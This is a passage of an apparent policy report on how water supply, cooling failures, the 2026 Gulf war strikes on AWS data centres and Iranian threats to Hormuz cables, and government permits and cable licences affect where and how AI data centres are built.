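Google has run data centres in The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 16,000 people on the Columbia River, since 2006. In 2021 it wanted to build two more, and some residents and fruit growers worried about the water. *The Oregonian*, a Portland newspaper, asked the city how much Google already used. The city refused, calling the figure a trade secret, and went to court to keep it confidential, but gave up after 13 months, in December 2022. The records showed that Google had taken about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's supply. Google (2023) reports consuming almost 275 million gallons there that year, and the difference is roughly what a site would send to the sewer.

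The objectors obtained the figures, but the expansion went ahead unchanged. Google paid for $28.5 million of improvements to the water system and transferred to the city water rights that had belonged to an aluminium smelter. The company says this gives the community more than 100 million gallons a year beyond what the new buildings need. Han and colleagues mention an Oregon town, apparently The Dalles, that cannot enlarge its reservoir without federal approval because the reservoir is on federal land.

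Objectors in Cerrillos did change the design. Chile had been in drought since 2010, and the site would have drawn on the aquifer under central Santiago. The residents' group MOSACAT organised protests and a local vote, and opponents challenged Google's environmental permit. In February 2024 an environmental court partly revoked the permit because the assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September Google said it would restart its application with an air-cooled design, so the site will probably never draw the 169 litres a second in Hao's comparison.

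Tucson, in the Arizona desert, relies mainly on the Colorado River, whose flow has been shrinking. In 2025 the developer Beale Infrastructure proposed a campus called Project Blue on 290 acres outside the city. At full size, its first phase would have used about 1,900 acre-feet (2.3 billion litres) of water a year, more than twice what Microsoft's Phoenix sites withdrew. Beale offered to build a pipeline for treated wastewater but wanted drinking water for about the first two years. The site could get city water only if Tucson annexed it. Residents formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition and packed public meetings, and on 6 August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing the land.

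Beale then kept the site, which Pima County had already agreed to sell and rezone, and redesigned the campus with closed-loop cooling that uses very little water but would need more electricity on hot days. In December Arizona's utility regulator approved the project's electricity contract. The council had protected the city's water but no longer had any say over the project.

The newest case is in Indiana, which is not a dry state. Meta announced in February 2026 that it was building a 1-gigawatt campus at Lebanon, in an industrial district that the state had created without enough water nearby. In 2023 the state had considered piping water from an aquifer beside the Wabash River, near Lafayette. People there objected, their county passed a moratorium on large water exports, and the governor halted the plan. The state then turned to a utility in Indianapolis.

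Han and colleagues, who do not name the company or the town, describe what appears to be the same project. The utility will add 25 million gallons a day for the district, and the new supply alone will cost $560 million. The data centre has closed-loop cooling but will still evaporate water outdoors in hot weather, so its allocation is 8 million gallons a day. The full allocation is due in 2031, and the campus may not be able to run at full capacity before then. This is the clearest of the four examples of water slowing an AI project, and the cause was a shortage of pipes and treatment plants.

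Unlike water bills, case studies like these show how a decision was made and who had the power to make it. But they are a poor guide to how often water stops a project, because journalists write about the projects that cause disputes. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis finding that two thirds of the data centres built or planned since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. Most of these presumably got their water without much trouble.

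### When cooling fails

The best-known cooling failure stopped trading at CME Group, the world's largest operator of futures exchanges, for more than ten hours. It began on the evening of 27 November 2025 at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, that CyrusOne runs for CME, and it halted trading in futures on shares, oil, currencies and government bonds. The temperature inside passed 100 °F (38 °C) despite freezing weather outside. CyrusOne later said that staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because it expected the fault to be short.

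Other failures had equally ordinary causes:

- In July 2022, when London passed 40 °C for the first time, several cooling systems failed together at a Google data centre there, and Google shut down part of its cloud service.
- In August 2023 a dip in the grid voltage tripped the chillers at a Microsoft data centre in Sydney. Staff had to restart them by hand, and the night shift was too small to do it in time.
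- In October 2023 a contractor working on an upgrade at an Equinix data centre in Singapore closed the wrong valves. About 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals failed at the banks DBS and Citibank.

Water shortages caused none of these failures, though in Sydney a few seconds of low voltage on the grid led to hours of lost service. War can damage a site's water and power from outside, as it did in the Gulf in 2026, but in peacetime the weak points have mostly been within the site itself.

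These were also mostly ordinary computers, which overheat more slowly than dense AI racks. AI companies' outage notices seldom give a physical cause, so if a cooling failure took down a chatbot, users might see only a period of errors. Ten idle hours would cost a campus like Microsoft's in Atlanta about $5.5 million, a large but bearable loss.

Cooling equipment could be a chokepoint if few companies made it, but the evidence for this is thin. Vertiv, a large supplier of power and cooling equipment for data centres, had an order backlog of about $15 billion at the end of 2025, roughly a year and a half of sales, but that includes a lot of electrical equipment. Several large manufacturers, including Trane, Carrier, Daikin and Johnson Controls, make chillers, which are also used in offices, hospitals and factories. Operators can also rent chillers, and CyrusOne brought in temporary units on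 the night of the CME failure. Demand is also uncertain. In January 2026, shares in several chiller makers fell sharply on the day that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's next chips could do without chillers.

### Hard limit or siting problem

Han and colleagues make the strongest case for water as a hard limit. They estimate that US data centres will need 697 million to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030 if their water use per unit of computing stays at the 2024 level. New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million. If operators cut their water use by 10 percent a year, they will need 227 million to 604 million. A site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment typically needs 0.5 million to 2.5 million gallons on a peak day. In the last national survey, from 2006, the average utility serving 50,000 to 100,000 people had 2.5 million gallons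 a day to spare. The researchers expect that utilities have similar or less spare capacity today.

Water is also hard to move. A developer can bring in gas turbines on trailers, but finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years. In Newton County, Georgia, a data centre asked for 6 million gallons a day, possibly all the county had left. A representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water". The University of Texas at Austin's *Data Centers Are Growing in Texas* (2026) estimates that data centres could account for 3 to 9 percent of the state's water use by 2040, including water used for power generation.

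Developers can, however, pay to overcome water constraints. Han and colleagues value the new water capacity at around $10 billion, with a high estimate of $58 billion, which is small beside the industry's spending on data centres. New cooling technologies can also handle hotter chips with little or no water, according to ITIF (2026). Google says that it uses air cooling or recycled water wherever the local source is at high risk. PPC Land reports that the site Google began building at Horndal, Sweden, in June 2026 is air-cooled, after residents had worried about a nearby lake. The projects in Cerrillos and Tucson also ended up with air cooling.

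Data centres that avoid water cooling use more electricity. Google says water cooling can cut a data centre's energy use by about 10 percent. A campus that draws 1 gigawatt with evaporative cooling would then need about 1.1 gigawatts without it. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost nearly $80 million a year. Microsoft's smaller Atlanta campus costs about $4.8 billion a year, so few developers would abandon a project over this added cost.

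Getting the extra power is the harder part, particularly in summer. Han and colleagues cite company figures showing that evaporative cooling uses 25 to 35 percent less electricity than dry cooling when grid demand peaks. A campus that needed 750 megawatts on a hot day with evaporative cooling might need 1,000 with dry cooling, unless it used warmer coolant or ran fewer chips.

Generating the extra electricity for dry cooling also consumes water. Evaporative cooling consumes up to about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour on site. By Google's figure, dry cooling needs about 0.11 kilowatt-hours more for each kilowatt-hour. Power plants would consume 0.2 litres to supply that extra electricity by Guidi and Dominici's figure, or 0.5 litres by the Berkeley figure, so dry cooling usually saves water overall. On the hottest days, the larger electricity penalty could eliminate the saving if the Berkeley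 figure is used, though the water would be consumed at a power plant, possibly in another river basin.

For AI as a whole, the evidence better fits the view that water is a constraint on where data centers are built. Water can delay a campus by years, as it may in Indiana, but most developers can change the design, pay for pipes or build elsewhere. In Tucson, the redesign took only a few months. Water is hardest to work around where power is also short, because the remedy for one shortage makes the other worse.

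A water utility can influence how a campus is cooled more easily than whether it gets built. Its influence is greatest before construction, when the developer only has to change the design if the utility refuses to supply water. A utility could also threaten to restrict water to a campus that already relies on evaporative cooling. This would be serious on a hot day, but utilities have little reason to do it to a customer that pays its bills.

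## The 2026 Gulf war as a test of all three connections

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran struck back at Gulf states that host American bases. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported in late November that they were still exchanging strikes, that the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and that Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route into the Persian Gulf.

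Iranian drones wrecked data centres early in the war. Iran then demanded fees for the cables under the strait, threatened to cut them, and named a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi as a target.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had three availability zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and three in Bahrain. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces the updates AWS posted for its UAE customers, which give an almost hourly account of the first three days.

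At about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March, what AWS at first called "objects" hit a data centre in one of its UAE zones and started a fire. The fire brigade cut the power to the building, including the backup generators. Batteries and generators protect a site when the grid fails, but they can't be run in a burning building. AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

The other two zones kept working for about 17 hours, until one of them lost power on the morning of 2 March. AWS then confirmed that drones had struck two of its UAE facilities directly and that another had landed close enough to a Bahrain facility to damage it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, a data centre research body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

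AWS reported structural damage, power disruption and water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* adds that cooling systems suffered mechanical failures. Each kind of damage slows repair of the others. Engineers can't test the chillers without power, can't safely switch on wet electrical equipment, and can't start either job until someone has declared the building safe to enter.

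AWS revised its expectations repeatedly:

| When | What AWS expected or found in the UAE |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Power back within several hours |
| 2 March | At least a day to recover |
| Early on 3 March | A prolonged recovery, because of the physical damage |
| After further strikes in April | Several months of repairs, with billing suspended |
| 15 September | Data held only in the first zone to be hit is lost for good |

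Bahrain fared worse. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second zone there failed in April, taking the whole region offline, and that AWS has given up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain. AWS promised customers there another update in early 2027. In September, it was still working on the other two zones in the UAE and replacing the damaged equipment. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach.

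### Why the backup zones failed

AWS's main storage service, S3, keeps data in several zones so that it can survive the total loss of one. It survived the first loss, but when the second zone went down, customers' attempts to save and read files failed at high rates.

By 3 March AWS had changed its software so that customers could save and retrieve new files, but many older files were unavailable until engineers repaired the buildings. The surviving zone evidently lacked some of the data needed to rebuild them. That is what one would expect from a common storage method that splits each file into two halves, calculates a third piece from both, and puts one piece in each zone. The method takes 1.5 times the file's size in storage, compared with three times for three full copies, but rebuilding a file requires any two of the three pieces.

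Such designs assume that zones rarely fail together. If each of three zones were down for one day a year, at random, two of them would overlap for only about 12 minutes a year. That calculation doesn't apply in a war, because an enemy who has hit one zone is more likely to hit the next. The zones in a region are also fairly close together, because the service has to copy data between them without making customers wait. A few tens of kilometres is enough to protect against a fire or a flood, but Iranian drones can fly much farther.

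The failure of the first zone also made it harder for customers to leave. Demand jumped in the two healthy zones, and some customers had to wait for machines or take a different type. Others could not detach their internet addresses from failed machines until AWS changed its software about 13 hours after the fire. When the second zone failed, nobody could start new machines anywhere in the region, and the console and command-line tools for managing systems stopped working properly. AWS gave priority to the backup and data-transfer tools that customers needed to leave.

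The outage spread to almost every AWS service in the UAE, including rented computers, databases and monitoring. According to Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, three large banks (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank) and the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan reported significant outages, and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem went down.

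Christian describes the strikes as simultaneous, but the 17 hours between them mattered to customers. From the first afternoon, AWS recommended that customers use other zones or regions if they could. Those who moved to another UAE zone had to move again the next day, while those who moved out of the country were safe. Staying in the UAE must have looked sensible at first, especially as AWS was still describing a local power fault.

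### Rules that kept data in the country

AWS advised customers to restore their systems in Europe, the United States or Asia. Distance was not much of an obstacle. Frankfurt is roughly 4,800 kilometres from Dubai, so the round trip through fibre adds at least 50 milliseconds, a delay that users of a banking app would barely notice.

Data residency rules were a bigger obstacle, because they require many government agencies, banks and hospitals to keep their data inside the country. Christian writes that these customers could not legally move to a working region and had to wait out the outage. In the future, keeping a backup in London or Frankfurt might bring them heavy fines, while a backup at home might be destroyed along with the original. He thinks governments may eventually have to amend the rules.

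A bank could partly solve this by keeping a second copy with another cloud company in the same country, which is lawful but leaves the copy exposed to the same war. It could also store an encrypted copy abroad and keep the key at home. That would meet the main purpose of most such rules, which is to stop foreigners reading the data, but it would probably still break a rule that bans exporting the data.

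Data residency rules may also affect AI companies. Gulf governments want AI services that run on local data inside their borders, and a rule that ties a service to one small country prevents it from moving when that country is under attack.

Customers who could leave needed the network to copy their data abroad, which takes about 22 hours for a company with 100 terabytes of records and a 10 Gbit/s connection. The Gulf's international links kept working in March, so the network was the only connection that helped customers recover from damage to the others. If the cables had failed in the same week, many more customers would have been stuck with whatever was left in the damaged zones.

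### Iran's stated reason

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed the strikes and said it hit the Bahrain site because AWS hosts work for the US military there. AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said sensitive military systems run in facilities inside the United States, but that the strikes might have affected contractors' data and other non-operational material.

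If Gorman is right, the strikes did little direct military damage. But an American company still lost two cloud regions, and daily life was disrupted in two countries that host American forces, which may have been enough for Iran. The Uptime Institute's point that the strikes were a first matters because, before March, a cloud company could assume that no state would treat an ordinary data centre as a military target.

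AWS as a whole hardly suffered. Haranas reports record AWS revenue of $42.2 billion for the second quarter of 2026, even though the Bahrain region was offline for the whole quarter.

### Cables, ships and stalled construction

The war has mostly caused delays for subsea cables. The reports of Iranian threats in October and November do not mention any cable that Iran had already cut.

The war disrupted new cables first. The 2Africa Pearls branch is meant to link the Gulf states to Pakistan and India. It is part of the 2Africa system, which Meta and a group of telecoms companies own and Alcatel Submarine Networks, a French company, is building. Mauldin (2026), in *Navigating Hostile Waters*, expected the fighting to delay the branch and other planned Gulf cables. The law firm Steptoe later described a work stoppage that would probably last well beyond any peace deal, as construction in the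 Red Sea has been stalled since 2024. SeaMeWe-6, another new system, was meant to avoid the Red Sea conflict by going up the Gulf to Bahrain and then overland across Saudi Arabia, but that route led into the Gulf war.

Repairs were also a worry, because e-Marine, the UAE-based company that handles them in the Gulf, had only one of its five ships there in mid-March. With the strait closed, that ship would have to do every repair. At the worldwide rate of about one fault per cable every three or four years, half a dozen Gulf cables would have perhaps two faults a year, which one ship can easily manage in peacetime. The difficulty is keeping the ship safe and insured while it stays still to make a repair in waters where both sides have been attacking vessels.

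Whether repairs stopped is unclear. *Iran demands fees from US tech companies for undersea Internet cables*, a summary by the news aggregator FeedBagel, says the war suspended cable repairs in the region. This is plausible given the conditions, but it would not show whether any Gulf cable was waiting for repair. In the first weeks of the war, Mauldin said a repair ship was on hand and described the inability to use it as a risk.

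### The demand for permits and fees

In early May, with talks on ending the war under way, two Iranian news outlets close to the IRGC argued that the cables under the strait lie in Iran's sovereign territory. One of them, Tasnim, proposed three measures, according to Iran International, a broadcaster opposed to the Iranian government:

- Foreign companies would pay for a licence and then an annual renewal.
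- Large technology companies such as Meta, Amazon and Microsoft would have to operate under Iranian law.
- Iranian companies would have the exclusive right to maintain and repair the cables.

The idea came somewhat closer to becoming policy. Egypt Independent reports that lawmakers in Tehran discussed a plan, and military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari said on X, "We will impose fees on internet cables." On 18 May the IRGC threatened to put the cables under a "permit system", according to SubTel Forum's *Iran Threatens Permit System for Internet Cables Crossing Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

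The legal argument depends on where the cables lie, because a coastal state can set conditions for cables in its own territorial sea but not in a neighbour's. Mauldin says all the cables pass through the strait in Omani waters because their owners wanted to avoid Iran. bne IntelliNews' *The Strait of Hormuz is also a digital chokepoint* agrees, and adds that Iran has never permitted a cable in its territorial waters. Noon Post cites experts who told The Guardian that the cables run through Omani or international waters. Tasnim and Fars disagree, and The American Bazaar says it is unclear whether any of the cables cross Iranian waters.

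Some of the disagreement probably comes from geography. The strait is about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, and Iran and Oman each claim 12, so every cable there must be in one country's waters or the other's. The Jerusalem Post notes that one existing system also serves Iran, and any cable that lands in Iran must cross Iranian waters. The main lines through the strait could therefore all be in Omani waters, with a branch or two in Iranian waters. That would give Iran some authority over its own branch but none over traffic between, say, Qatar and India.

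### Whether Iran gained leverage

Iran did not collect its fees, as far as anyone has reported. Noon Post says the proposals were discussed in the media but never became official policy. American sanctions also bar the companies from paying Iran.

The demand was weak for other reasons too. The strait carries under 1 percent of international bandwidth, while Mauldin puts the Red Sea's share of global international demand at about 3 percent. Fars, the other outlet, claimed that a few days of disruption could do tens to hundreds of millions of dollars of damage. By comparison, AWS alone takes in about $460 million a day. Some coverage made the threat sound far larger. bne IntelliNews said more than 97 percent of global internet traffic runs along the seabed of the strait, apparently confusing this with the share of intercontinental traffic that uses subsea cables worldwide.

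The Gulf states themselves had more to fear, though sources disagree on how much. Mauldin's firm, TeleGeography, which maps these networks, lists land connections from Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar to Saudi Arabia, and from Kuwait to Iraq. It is a better source on this point than the Jerusalem Post's *Iran suspected of sending ships to map, operate against undersea internet cables*, which says that Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend entirely on cables through the strait. Most of the UAE's cables land on its east coast, outside the strait, and most of Saudi Arabia's bandwidth arrives by the Red Sea. But Mauldin warns that the land routes may not have room for all the traffic if several cables fail together, so Qatar might stay online with a very poor connection.

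| Country | Main ways around the strait |
|---|---|
| Bahrain, Qatar | Land links to Saudi Arabia |
| Kuwait | Land links to Saudi Arabia and Iraq |
| UAE | East coast cables, and land links to its neighbours |
| Saudi Arabia | Red Sea cables, which carry most of its traffic already |

Iran shares at least one cable system with its neighbours, so an indiscriminate attack could cut its own links. But that risk was less of a deterrent because Gulf Arab states use sea cables much more than Iran does, and the Iranian government had already shut off most of its people's internet access for nearly three months from late February.

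Iran's real power is physical. It can make the strait too dangerous for repair ships, whoever owns the seabed, but it cannot block Google's traffic while letting Microsoft's through. Only the cable's operators could do that. A licensing authority can offer a company something in return for compliance, but Iran could offer only not to attack.

By the autumn Tehran had largely stopped talking about licensing. On 23 October two Iranian security officials told Reuters that the country had detailed plans to attack Gulf cables if the United States and Israel resumed their campaign, and one said that Iran would try to prevent repairs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran plans attacks on Gulf undersea internet cables*. Yadollah Javani, an IRGC official, had said two days earlier that Iran could target seven cables. TeleGeography counts six systems, while The National (2026), citing the cable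 industry's protection body, reports five active segments. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute in Washington thought the threats were meant to make Gulf governments and American companies press Donald Trump for restraint.

In November the *Financial Times* reported that the maritime analytics firm Windward had tracked at least four ships behaving oddly near cables in the Gulf of Oman. Three were tankers under American sanctions and the fourth was a small Iranian fishing boat. They slowed, looped or stopped broadcasting their positions only when they reached a cable corridor, which Windward said was consistent with mapping the cables or placing explosives on them. This is better evidence than Windward's worldwide counts of drifting ships, because the firm compared these four with other vessels waiting nearby for oil cargoes. Windward is still inferring this from ship tracks, and nobody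 has reported finding an explosive. The location matters because these cables are outside the strait, on the side that the UAE relies on.

### Power, water and the planned AI campuses

AWS described power failures at individual buildings, which fits a fire brigade switching off the supply and does not suggest a regional blackout. Accounts of its outage do not mention a shortage of cooling water. The strikes damaged power and cooling equipment inside the sites, and the public grid and water supply seem to have played little part.

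That offers little reassurance for larger projects. Gulf cities depend heavily on desalinated seawater, and many desalination plants share a coastal site with a power station, so a single attack could reduce both supplies. The 1 GW campus that loses all its heat by evaporation would need about 47 million litres of water a day. At 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, which is typical of modern desalination, producing that water takes about 7 megawatts, under 1 percent of the campus's own demand. Desalinated water is therefore affordable for an AI company, but it comes from a few large plants that an enemy can target. Dry cooling would remove this dependence but use much more electricity in the Gulf climate.

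The biggest project is in Abu Dhabi, where the state-backed company G42 is developing a campus for up to 5 GW of AI computing, including Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI and its partners. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the full campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the country does now, which implies current national demand of about 20 GW. No American campus comes close to that share of US supply.

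Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper, reported in early September that work on the campus had continued through the war and that the companies had taken steps to protect their workers when the fighting was heaviest. It added that Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, was still planning more than 6 GW in Saudi Arabia and seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Humain says it is on schedule.

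Less than a week later, Reuters cited six people who said the UAE was quietly revising the 5 GW plan because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single campus of ten square miles. Iran had named the project as a target, and in October a senior security official, Mohsen Rezaei, again warned that AI facilities in the Gulf could be hit.

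In December, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the first two buildings were complete, with a combined 200 megawatts. The reports are consistent if the builders finished what they had started and the redesign applies to the rest. The 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the planned total, so most of the money is still uncommitted and the planners can still change a lot. At the price of Microsoft's Atlanta campus, the two buildings and their chips would be worth about $7.6 billion.

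Splitting the campus into separate sites would protect it from a single strike, but each site would need its own substation, cooling plant and fibre. Training across the sites should be manageable, because large AI companies routinely run links of a few tens of terabits per second over short distances on land. Builders can also put the computers behind thick concrete, but a cooling system has to release its heat outside, and transformers usually stand in the open.

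The redesign is the clearest change the war has forced on an AI project, and the drones probably did more to cause it than any demand for cable fees. Iran gained some influence over how the UAE builds, but did not persuade the UAE to stop building or OpenAI to leave.

### From cloud sites to frontier AI

The data centres that Iran hit hosted systems for banks, shops and government. The affected services included SageMaker, which AWS customers use to build and run machine-learning models, but nobody has reported that the strikes interrupted the training of a frontier model. The sites were small compared with AI campuses, although AWS has not published their capacity.

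Some of the experience applies directly to AI campuses, which depend on the same chain of transformers, pumps and chillers and whose racks overheat faster than ordinary servers. A fire brigade would switch off an AI campus just as readily. The months-long wait for replacement parts would probably be longer, since Tom's Hardware was already warning that chip shortages could slow AWS's repairs.

Other parts of the case apply poorly to AI training. Much of the lasting harm in Bahrain and the UAE was lost customer data, which is less of a risk for a company training a model. It can copy checkpoints abroad during the run and send the finished model in minutes. After a strike it would still have the model but would need other chips, which would be hard to find. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity for AI is. A training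 campus also has no second zone to take over, because it is designed to have all its chips work on one job.

The war also left two of the three connections largely untested. Cables in the Gulf faced threats, and construction stopped, but no known attack showed how the land routes would cope. The AWS outages did not involve a failure of the grid or the water supply. The experience of 2026 therefore does not show that either would hold up in a longer war, or one in which Iran carried out its threats.

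Location also limits the comparison. Bahrain and the UAE are within easy reach of Iranian drones, but the United States, where most frontier training takes place, is not. The strikes are therefore weak evidence about the risk to a campus in Wisconsin or Texas, and much stronger evidence about the risk of moving frontier AI to the Gulf. That risk depends on how much of the planned capacity is built. Abu Dhabi now has 200 megawatts, compared with about 1,800 megawatts of computing equipment across Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites and OpenAI's campus in Abilene. Losing the Abu Dhabi capacity would be expensive for its owners and would slow OpenAI's work a little. A 5 GW campus would be more than two and a half times as large as those three American sites combined are today, and a few drones could then delay a frontier model by months.

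## How governments and voters have used permits and connections

Iran demanded fees for cables over which it had little legal authority. The United States, Singapore and several American states have much clearer powers over the connections that data centres need, and they have used some of those powers.

### American cable licences

The FCC's power over cable landings comes from the Cable Landing License Act of 1921, which lets the government withhold or revoke licences on national security grounds. The State Department must approve each decision. The FCC has usually sent applications to Team Telecom, a committee of the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments that looks for risks to security and law enforcement.

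These reviews have become slow. *Modernizing Subsea Cable Oversight*, by the telecoms industry association TIA, says that licensing used to take about nine months and that some applicants now wait well over three years. *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era* (Frazier, 2026) adds that critics find Team Telecom's decisions unpredictable.

Under rules it adopted in August 2025, the FCC presumes that it will refuse any applicant that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or directs, and any cable that would land in an adversary's territory. Licence holders also may not sign new capacity leases that would let such a company install or manage a cable's terminal equipment. Greenberg Traurig lists the adversaries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela.

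In June 2026 the FCC extended the restrictions to equipment, barring new cables from using important components that an adversary-controlled company designed, made or assembled. The draft order, FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), covers components ranging from amplifiers to network management software, and notes that power feed equipment could be used to turn a cable off. Owners of existing cables can keep such equipment but may not add more.

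Under the draft's one exception, cable owners could still hire adversary-controlled companies to repair the underwater part of a cable if they told the FCC within 30 days. The FCC reasoned that some regions have hardly any other repair ships nearby. The United States could legally have barred companies such as S.B. Submarine Systems from this work, but doing so would have lengthened its own outages.

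The second order also lets companies skip the Team Telecom review if they have run cables without incident and can certify that they meet ten high security standards (FCC, 2026). These include reporting security incidents within 72 hours and filing yearly reports on who leases capacity. For a company that might otherwise wait more than three years, skipping the review is probably a stronger incentive than any fine.

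Much of this is not yet in force. The official notice, FCC (2026), gives 25 September 2026 as the effective date but delays many sections indefinitely, including the one that contained the equipment ban in the June draft. The FCC also delayed parts of the 2025 order and announced an effective date for some of them only in July 2026.

Two large AI developers, Google and Meta, already accept conditions like these. The draft takes its definition of important equipment from security agreements they signed with the government in late 2025 for the Bulikula and Anjana cables. The agreements let officials influence the companies' cable suppliers, but not their other suppliers.

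### A cable that lost its Hong Kong link

The Pacific Light Cable Network is an example of how a refusal can affect a cable project. Google, Facebook and a Hong Kong company planned a 12,800-kilometre cable from Los Angeles to Hong Kong, with branches to Taiwan and the Philippines. The Hong Kong company's ultimate parent was Dr. Peng, a telecoms group based in mainland China.

On 17 June 2020 Team Telecom advised the FCC to reject the Hong Kong connection and the Chinese-owned partner. NTIA's *Executive Branch Recommendation for a Partial Denial and Partial Grant* (2020) supported licensing the rest if the American owners first signed security agreements. By then the companies had laid most of the cable. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google and Facebook already suspected a refusal and were seeking a narrower licence covering Taiwan and the Philippines.

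The companies got the permit in early 2022, about three and a half years after the cable had been due to open. Their agreements required them to assess the risk to sensitive data every year and to be able to stop traffic within 24 hours. The Hong Kong section went unused. In 2021, Facebook and its partners also withdrew their application for another cable between California and Hong Kong.

The US government had effective control over the cable. It changed the route when the cable was nearly finished, and Google and Facebook, two of the richest companies in the world, complied. It could do this because a cable to Los Angeles must enter American territory, and because the FCC could refuse one branch without disrupting traffic on cables already in service. The decision restricted where data could travel but did not limit which models Google and Facebook could train.

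### Pressure on Chile

The United States has less power over cables that never reach its shores, though it can still pressure other governments. China Mobile wants to build the Chile China Express cable from Chile to Hong Kong. On 20 February 2026 the State Department revoked the visas of three senior Chilean officials over the project, accusing them of undermining regional security. President Gabriel Boric called the move a surprise, but two of the officials later told *The New York Times* that the government had known since January that it was coming, according to T13's *Cable chino* (2026).

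The American ambassador then said the project was over, though Chile has never said so. El Mostrador's *Cable China Express sigue en evaluación a cinco meses de crisis* (2026) reported in July that the telecoms regulator had asked the Chinese company for more information. In late September the telecoms minister said the review was still going on (Vargas, *Chinese Undersea Cable to Chile Still Under Review Despite US Objections*, 2026). Gilberto Aranda, an academic at the University of Chile, expects the new president, José Antonio Kast, to leave the cable on pause while he balances relations with Washington and Beijing (El Mostrador, *Gilberto Aranda*, 2026).

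Nine months of pressure have therefore produced a delay but no decision, which may suit Washington almost as well as a refusal. The episode also shows how hard these cases are to count, because Chile could call it an ordinary review.

### Disconnecting data centres in Texas

Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, gives Texas the most direct power over a data centre's electricity of any American law. It applies to customers that want 75 megawatts or more, and the Public Utility Commission may lower the threshold. Besides the study fee and disclosures that it demands from applicants, the law covers three situations:

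- **Blackouts.** A large site that connects after 2025 must have equipment that allows its utility to cut it off when ERCOT orders rolling blackouts.
- **Shortages.** ERCOT can tell large sites with backup generators to switch to them or reduce demand before a shortage gets that far.
- **Sites beside existing power plants.** The commission can reject the arrangement or attach conditions to it, such as making power available to the grid in an emergency.

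The law also creates a voluntary programme that pays large sites to cut demand with at least a day's notice. The law left the details to the commission, which split them into separate rule-making projects on connection standards, load forecasts, sites beside power plants and the paid programme. Which sites get connected now depends on the batch studies that the commission approved in June 2026 and the audit and pause that Abbott ordered that August.

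As far as is publicly known, the disconnection power has never been used against a data centre. It is meant for emergencies like the February 2021 winter storm, when ERCOT cut up to 20 gigawatts of demand and the blackouts lasted about 70 hours. Disconnecting all 5.7 gigawatts of large loads operating in Texas in early 2026 would have covered little more than a quarter of that amount, and most of those sites are exempt because they connected before 2026.

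A 70-hour disconnection would delay a 100-day training run by only about three days. The law's purpose is reliability, so ERCOT would have to reconnect the site when the emergency ended. The commission's powers over sites beside power plants also concern grid reliability. Officials could not rely on the law's text to stop a particular model.

The pause has affected far more capacity than the disconnection rule, and its future depends on a new governor. Gina Hinojosa, who won the November election, had called on Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). The governor appoints members of the Public Utility Commission to staggered terms, so Hinojosa will be able to change its membership only gradually.

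### Federal land with conditions on AI

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It required the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three federal sites where private companies could build data centres for frontier AI. A developer would lease the land, pay for construction and bring enough new clean power to match the data centre's demand.

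Two of the conditions went beyond energy and construction. Developers had to follow security standards that protected model weights, the parameter files that make up a finished model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They also had to work with the government's AI Safety Institute to evaluate the national security risks of models they developed or ran on the site.

This was an attempt to use land and power to influence how companies develop AI. The government was acting as a landlord, which gave it much more freedom than a utility regulator has. A landlord can ask for almost anything in a lease, but the tenant can look elsewhere. Federal sites were attractive mainly because they promised faster access to power and permits, so a company that already had a campus under construction, as OpenAI's partners did in Abilene, had little need of them.

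Biden's order was never tested. In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 possible sites and asked developers for ideas. On 23 July President Donald Trump revoked the order and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, which speeds up permits for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or meet other criteria, such as a $500 million investment. The new order does not require model evaluations. On 24 July the department chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. There is no public record of any developer signing a lease under Biden's terms.

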